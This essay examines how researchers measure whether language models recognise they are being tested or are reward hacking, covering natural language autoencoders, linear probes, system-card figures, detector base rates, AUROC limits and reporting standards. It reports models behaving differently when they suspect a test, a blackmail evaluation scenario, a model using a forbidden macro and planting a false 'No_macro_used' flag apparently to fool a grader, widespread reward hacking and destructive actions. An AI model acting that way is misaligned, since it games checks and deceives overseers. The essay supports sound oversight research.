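The most detailed public account of such a measurement is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, in which Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they used in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

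If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the mean of all the vectors, the share of variance that survives the trip through text is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20–40% of the variance was lost.

Unlike a probe, an NLA has no labels for test recognition and gives no score for it. Another language model, the grader, classifies each description the NLA produces by whether it refers to a test, so either the description or the classification can be wrong. Like a pattern test, an NLA uses the whole activation vector. The researchers also scaled every vector to length 1, so the NLA cannot respond to a change that only makes the vector longer.

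The descriptions are often wrong about details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, their claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, and their claims about specific quotes or numbers 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens. They could measure these error rates by checking the claims against the input text, but there is no such check for claims about what the model believes.

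### Sixteen evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and got a description of the activation at each. They counted the transcript as test-aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. A second grader checked whether the model had voiced any suspicion in the transcript itself.

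They applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Stated suspicion exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, in which the model learns that an engineer plans to retire it and that it could blackmail him. On that evaluation, NLA-measured awareness was less frequent than stated suspicion.

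The sampling rule explains part of that reversal. If a share $s$ of a response's tokens show signs of recognition, the chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is about $1-(1-s)^{50}$. For $s = 1\%$ this is about 40%, so the rule would miss most such transcripts. But sampling can't explain why even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention a test.

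The same rule magnifies false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions, independently of one another, would count about 40% of all unaware transcripts as aware. The actual false alarm rate was probably much lower. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor, just below their 5% mark. But two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14% (95% confidence interval), so a result slightly above 5% is weak evidence that the model recognized the evaluation. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the method can mistake a discussion of testing for awareness of being tested.

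Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measurement changed as expected when they changed the situation. The comparison with real use was one check. In another, they steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference at every layer raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measurement on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

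Together these checks are good evidence that the measurement responds to something related to tests, but they leave some doubt about what. The steering vector was presumably present in the activations that the verbaliser read, so part of its effect may be mechanical. Rewriting the prompts to remove their artificiality also removed familiar formats. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a chatty message from someone who had just run the experiment. One of the descriptions that counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a programming benchmark. A model could recognise the style of a benchmark without expecting anyone to judge its answer.

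Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measured rate rises and falls with the model's belief that it is in a test. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes this 20% of the time, and they call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. The results can therefore support comparisons, such as a claim that one evaluation prompts more recognition than another. They do not show whether recognition changed the model's behavior.

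### Linear probes for test recognition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might serve the same purpose. Researchers have built such probes for open-weight models, whose activations anyone can record. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared 200 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with 200 evaluation prompts, and repeated the analysis with ten random seeds. Linear probes separated the two sets in models of every size and architecture tested. The label is therefore decodable, but benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in tone, length and layout, and a probe could use any of these differences.

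*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) controls for some simple cues. It compares its probes with classifiers that see only the prompt's length or special tokens, and with random directions that have the same statistics as the trained probes. A probe that beats these baselines is using more than length or special tokens, though it may still be using style.

It also helps to test on data from another source. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) computed difference-in-means directions from 203 pairs of synthetic prompts, then scored them on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which has its own labels for test and deployment. According to the paper, a positive mean score doesn't necessarily mean "more like a test", because the directions came from answer tokens and the scores combined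 tokens differently.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 35 models, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 on SAD. The best layer was typically a little before the middle of the network. Adding the probe's direction at a single layer barely affected behaviour in three of the models, changing the behavioural AUC by at most 0.017. The paper concludes that the intervention has to be stronger and spread over several layers, and uses such steering in its main analyses. The single-layer result would also be consistent with the model hardly using that direction.

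### What system cards report

System cards report figures from several kinds of measurement. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of activations found the model privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Comments voicing this suspicion were about 30% more frequent than with Opus 4.6, which is a relative increase rather than a share of transcripts. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and different phrasing, not to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

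Anthropic also searched the transcripts of Mythos Preview's training for misconduct. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes how an automated system selected sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). The system flagged transcripts in which these features reached their 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, about 1% of them will exceed the threshold for each feature however the model behaves. The number of flags then doesn't measure how common misconduct is, but the flags are useful for the episodes they help reviewers find.

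Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in one transcript, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used one anyway and added a variable called No_macro_used with the value True. The NLA descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead a grader, a motive the model had not mentioned in its own text. Anyone who reads the code can confirm the macro and the false variable, but the evidence for the motive comes mainly from the NLA.

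Later cards contain similar claims about a model's inner state. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Anthropic also says that evaluation awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". Activations associated with wrongdoing are not enough to establish awareness, because they could also occur when the model reads about a forbidden action. A useful control would compare activations when the model takes the action with those when it reads about someone else taking it.

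Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, concludes that the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low, as set out in the company's August risk report. Readers cannot tell from such a conclusion how much weight the developer gave to internal measurements. The same difficulty arises with newer models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It listed interpretability research among the evidence it uses, along with training monitoring, transcript reviews and external tests.

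OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra is mainly about monitoring. OpenAI monitors all tool-using activity in its external deployment of the model for signs of misalignment, and reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. In its system card, OpenAI also discusses how evaluation awareness limits its alignment results. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra samples at high reasoning effort. This figure can't be compared with the 29% for Mythos Preview unless both come from the same kind of evidence and similar tasks. Stated suspicion, a grader's reading of an NLA description and a probe score above a threshold are different measures.

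### Reward-hacking probes and their labels

A probe becomes a detector once someone sets the score that triggers an alarm. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire announced probes meant for this use. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a difference-in-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. The company sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in these results, and independent replication would be valuable.

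To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests. This is evidence that the direction is connected with gaming a measure. It also suggests that the direction could cause false alarms, because a text about cheating can activate it when no one is cheating. For example, it might activate when an agent reads a bug report about a manipulated test.

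Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across three open-weight models and three benchmarks for AI agents. The behaviours it describes include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution despite instructions not to. The first two need not involve cheating. If they are enough for a positive label, a probe could score well partly by detecting when a model recognises a test. A stricter definition would then change both the rate of hacking and the probe's measured accuracy.

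### What an alarm means when hacking is rare

Suppose a detector flags 95% of rollouts that contain a hack and 1% of honest rollouts. (These figures are illustrative, not Goodfire's.) If one rollout in 1,000 contains a hack, a million rollouts include 1,000 with hacks, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest rollouts. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged rollouts, about 9%, contain a hack.

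In general, with prevalence $\pi$, detection rate $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The same detector gives very different results as the prevalence changes.

| Rollouts with a hack | Alarms that are correct | Unflagged rollouts with a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 99% | 5% |
| 96% | over 99.9% | 55% |

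At the highest hacking rate in Goodfire's benchmarks, nearly every alarm from this detector would be right, but more than half of the rollouts it passed would contain a hack. If hacking is rare in real use, many of its alarms would be wrong, but few of the rollouts it passed would contain a hack. A report that gives the share of correct alarms on a benchmark should also say how common hacking is in that benchmark.

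A benchmark that consists mostly of hacks is also poorly suited to measuring false alarms. If 96% of rollouts are hacks, 1,000 rollouts include only 40 honest ones. Even if the detector flagged none of those 40, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate was below about 7%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest rollouts without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

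Alarms that are correct 9% of the time can still be useful. A reviewer could read 10,940 rollouts instead of a million and find 95% of the hacks. A second, slower check with the same error rates would leave about 1,000 alarms, 90% of them correct, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. The mistakes often won't be independent, because an honest rollout that discusses cheating may trigger both.

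It would be a serious mistake to report the share of flagged rollouts as the rate of hacking. In the example, the detector flags 1.094% of rollouts, about 11 times the true rate. If $q$ is the flagged share, a corrected estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q-f}{t-f} = \frac{0.01094-0.01}{0.95-0.01} = 0.001.$$

This works only if we know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If we thought it was 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. The same concern applies to test-recognition rates near the noise floor.

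### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

AUROC compares randomly chosen positive and negative cases, so it does not depend on how common positives are or where the threshold is set. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore perform very differently when used as alarms.

Suppose detector A scores 99% of hacks above every honest rollout and the remaining 1% below every honest rollout. Detector B scores 99% of honest rollouts below every hack and the remaining 1% above every hack. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a threshold for A can catch 99% of hacks with no false alarms. Any threshold for B that catches a hack also flags the highest-scoring 1% of honest rollouts, so at most about 9% of its alarms can be correct.

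Even with less extreme score distributions, a probe with a high AUROC can miss many hacks when few false alarms are allowed. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 58% at 0.1%. Catching 95% at a false-alarm rate of 1% would require an AUROC of about 0.9975. Researchers should therefore report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate an operator could tolerate.

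The rule for choosing the threshold also affects what share of alarms are correct. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) sets the threshold for its test-recognition probes by maximising Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This weights the two rates equally, which is reasonable for comparing models on a balanced dataset but unsuitable for detecting a rare event. In the reward-hacking example, a threshold with 95% detection and 1% false alarms has a J of 0.94, while one with 80% detection and 0.01% false alarms has a J of 0.80, so maximising J would select the first. At a prevalence of 0.1%, however, only 9% of the first threshold's alarms would be correct, compared with 89% of the second's.

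The 2025 paper also chose the threshold on the same SAD data it used to compute AUROC. This does not affect the AUROC, but it would inflate any accuracy reported at that threshold on the same data.

### What a null result rules out

Equal layer averages rule out almost nothing about what a layer encodes, because the average keeps only one of the layer's thousands of dimensions. A failed linear probe rules out more, because it shows that the probe, trained and tested on one dataset, did not find a usable difference at the chosen layers and tokens. Neither result shows that the variable is absent.

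An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much a null result can depend on the layer. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An NLA just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. NLAs two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the individual biases but not the general concept. Sparse autoencoders also found some individual biases but not the general concept. An auditor with only the later layer or only the sparse autoencoders could have concluded that the model did not represent what it was doing.

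The NLA measurements of Opus 4.6 also came from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. Both NLA-measured and stated awareness were near zero on six of the nine alignment evaluations that the researchers reanalysed. The model may have taken those scenarios as real, or it may have represented them as tests at other layers or at tokens outside the sample.

A null result puts an upper limit on how common test recognition is only if someone has measured the detector's detection rate on similar transcripts. With no flags among 300 transcripts, we can be 95% confident that the detector would flag fewer than about 1% of similar transcripts. If it catches 40% of cases of test recognition, as the any-of-50 rule would when 1% of tokens show signs of it, then up to about 2.5% of transcripts could still contain recognition. Training can also weaken a probe's validity by changing the activations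 it relies on.

### What outsiders can check

Someone who can only send prompts to a model can't check a claim about its activations, but they can test some predictions about its behaviour, such as whether it acts differently when an evaluation looks more realistic. Sometimes they can't check behavioural results either. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers found that the result depended on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and that it apparently could not be reproduced through the public interface.

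The training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models are public, so outsiders can test the method on those models. This could reveal general faults, such as a tendency to mention tests when the topic is evaluation, but it wouldn't confirm the rates measured in Opus 4.6.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the deception team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that outside researchers are building evaluations "somewhat blind to what labs already know". The team asks developers to share evidence of how well their monitoring works at scale, and to explain which properties of a lie detector matter most to them, such as speed, accuracy or the false-alarm rate. It is optimistic about methods that read activations, but considers it underexplored whether a probe trained on one kind of data can be trusted on another.

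Developers could make their results easier to check without releasing a model's weights. If they published the score and label of every test case, outsiders could recompute the AUROC, try other thresholds and look for subgroups in which the probe fails. Outsiders would still have to trust that the scores came from the stated layer. A blind test would add evidence about whether the probe transfers to new prompts. An outside evaluator would write the prompts and withhold the labels, the developer would return a score for each prompt, and the evaluator would calculate the accuracy. Without the labels, the developer could not tune the threshold to them.

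### What a report should state

Many of these problems don't show in a single headline number. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness* trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers, and chose the best for each dataset. The paper states how many probes it compared, so readers can take this selection into account.

| Item | What the report should give |
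|---|---|
| Layer | the layer and the point within it where the researchers recorded activations, and how they chose it |
| Number of layers tried | every layer, pooling rule and type of probe they compared, and any correction for the search |
| Tokens | which tokens they used to fit the probe and which to score it, and how they combined them |
| Data | how each case got its label, what else differs between the conditions, and how they split the cases |
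| Baselines | results from the text alone, prompt length, random directions and the layer average |
| Transfer results | scores on data built in another way, including any below 0.5 |
| Threshold | the data that set it, the detection and false-alarm rates there, and the expected prevalence |
| Uncertainty | intervals based on the number of independent cases |

Suppose a developer reports testing a difference-in-means probe only at layer 40. The probe flagged 12 of 400 evaluation transcripts (3%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.2%) and, at the same threshold, 4 of 4,000 transcripts from real use. A text classifier with the same false-alarm rate flagged 5 of the 400 evaluation transcripts. Readers could see that the probe flagged evaluation transcripts about 30 times as often as those from real use, and that the text classifier did not account for most of the flags. They would still need the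 probe's detection rate to estimate how often the model had recognised a test.
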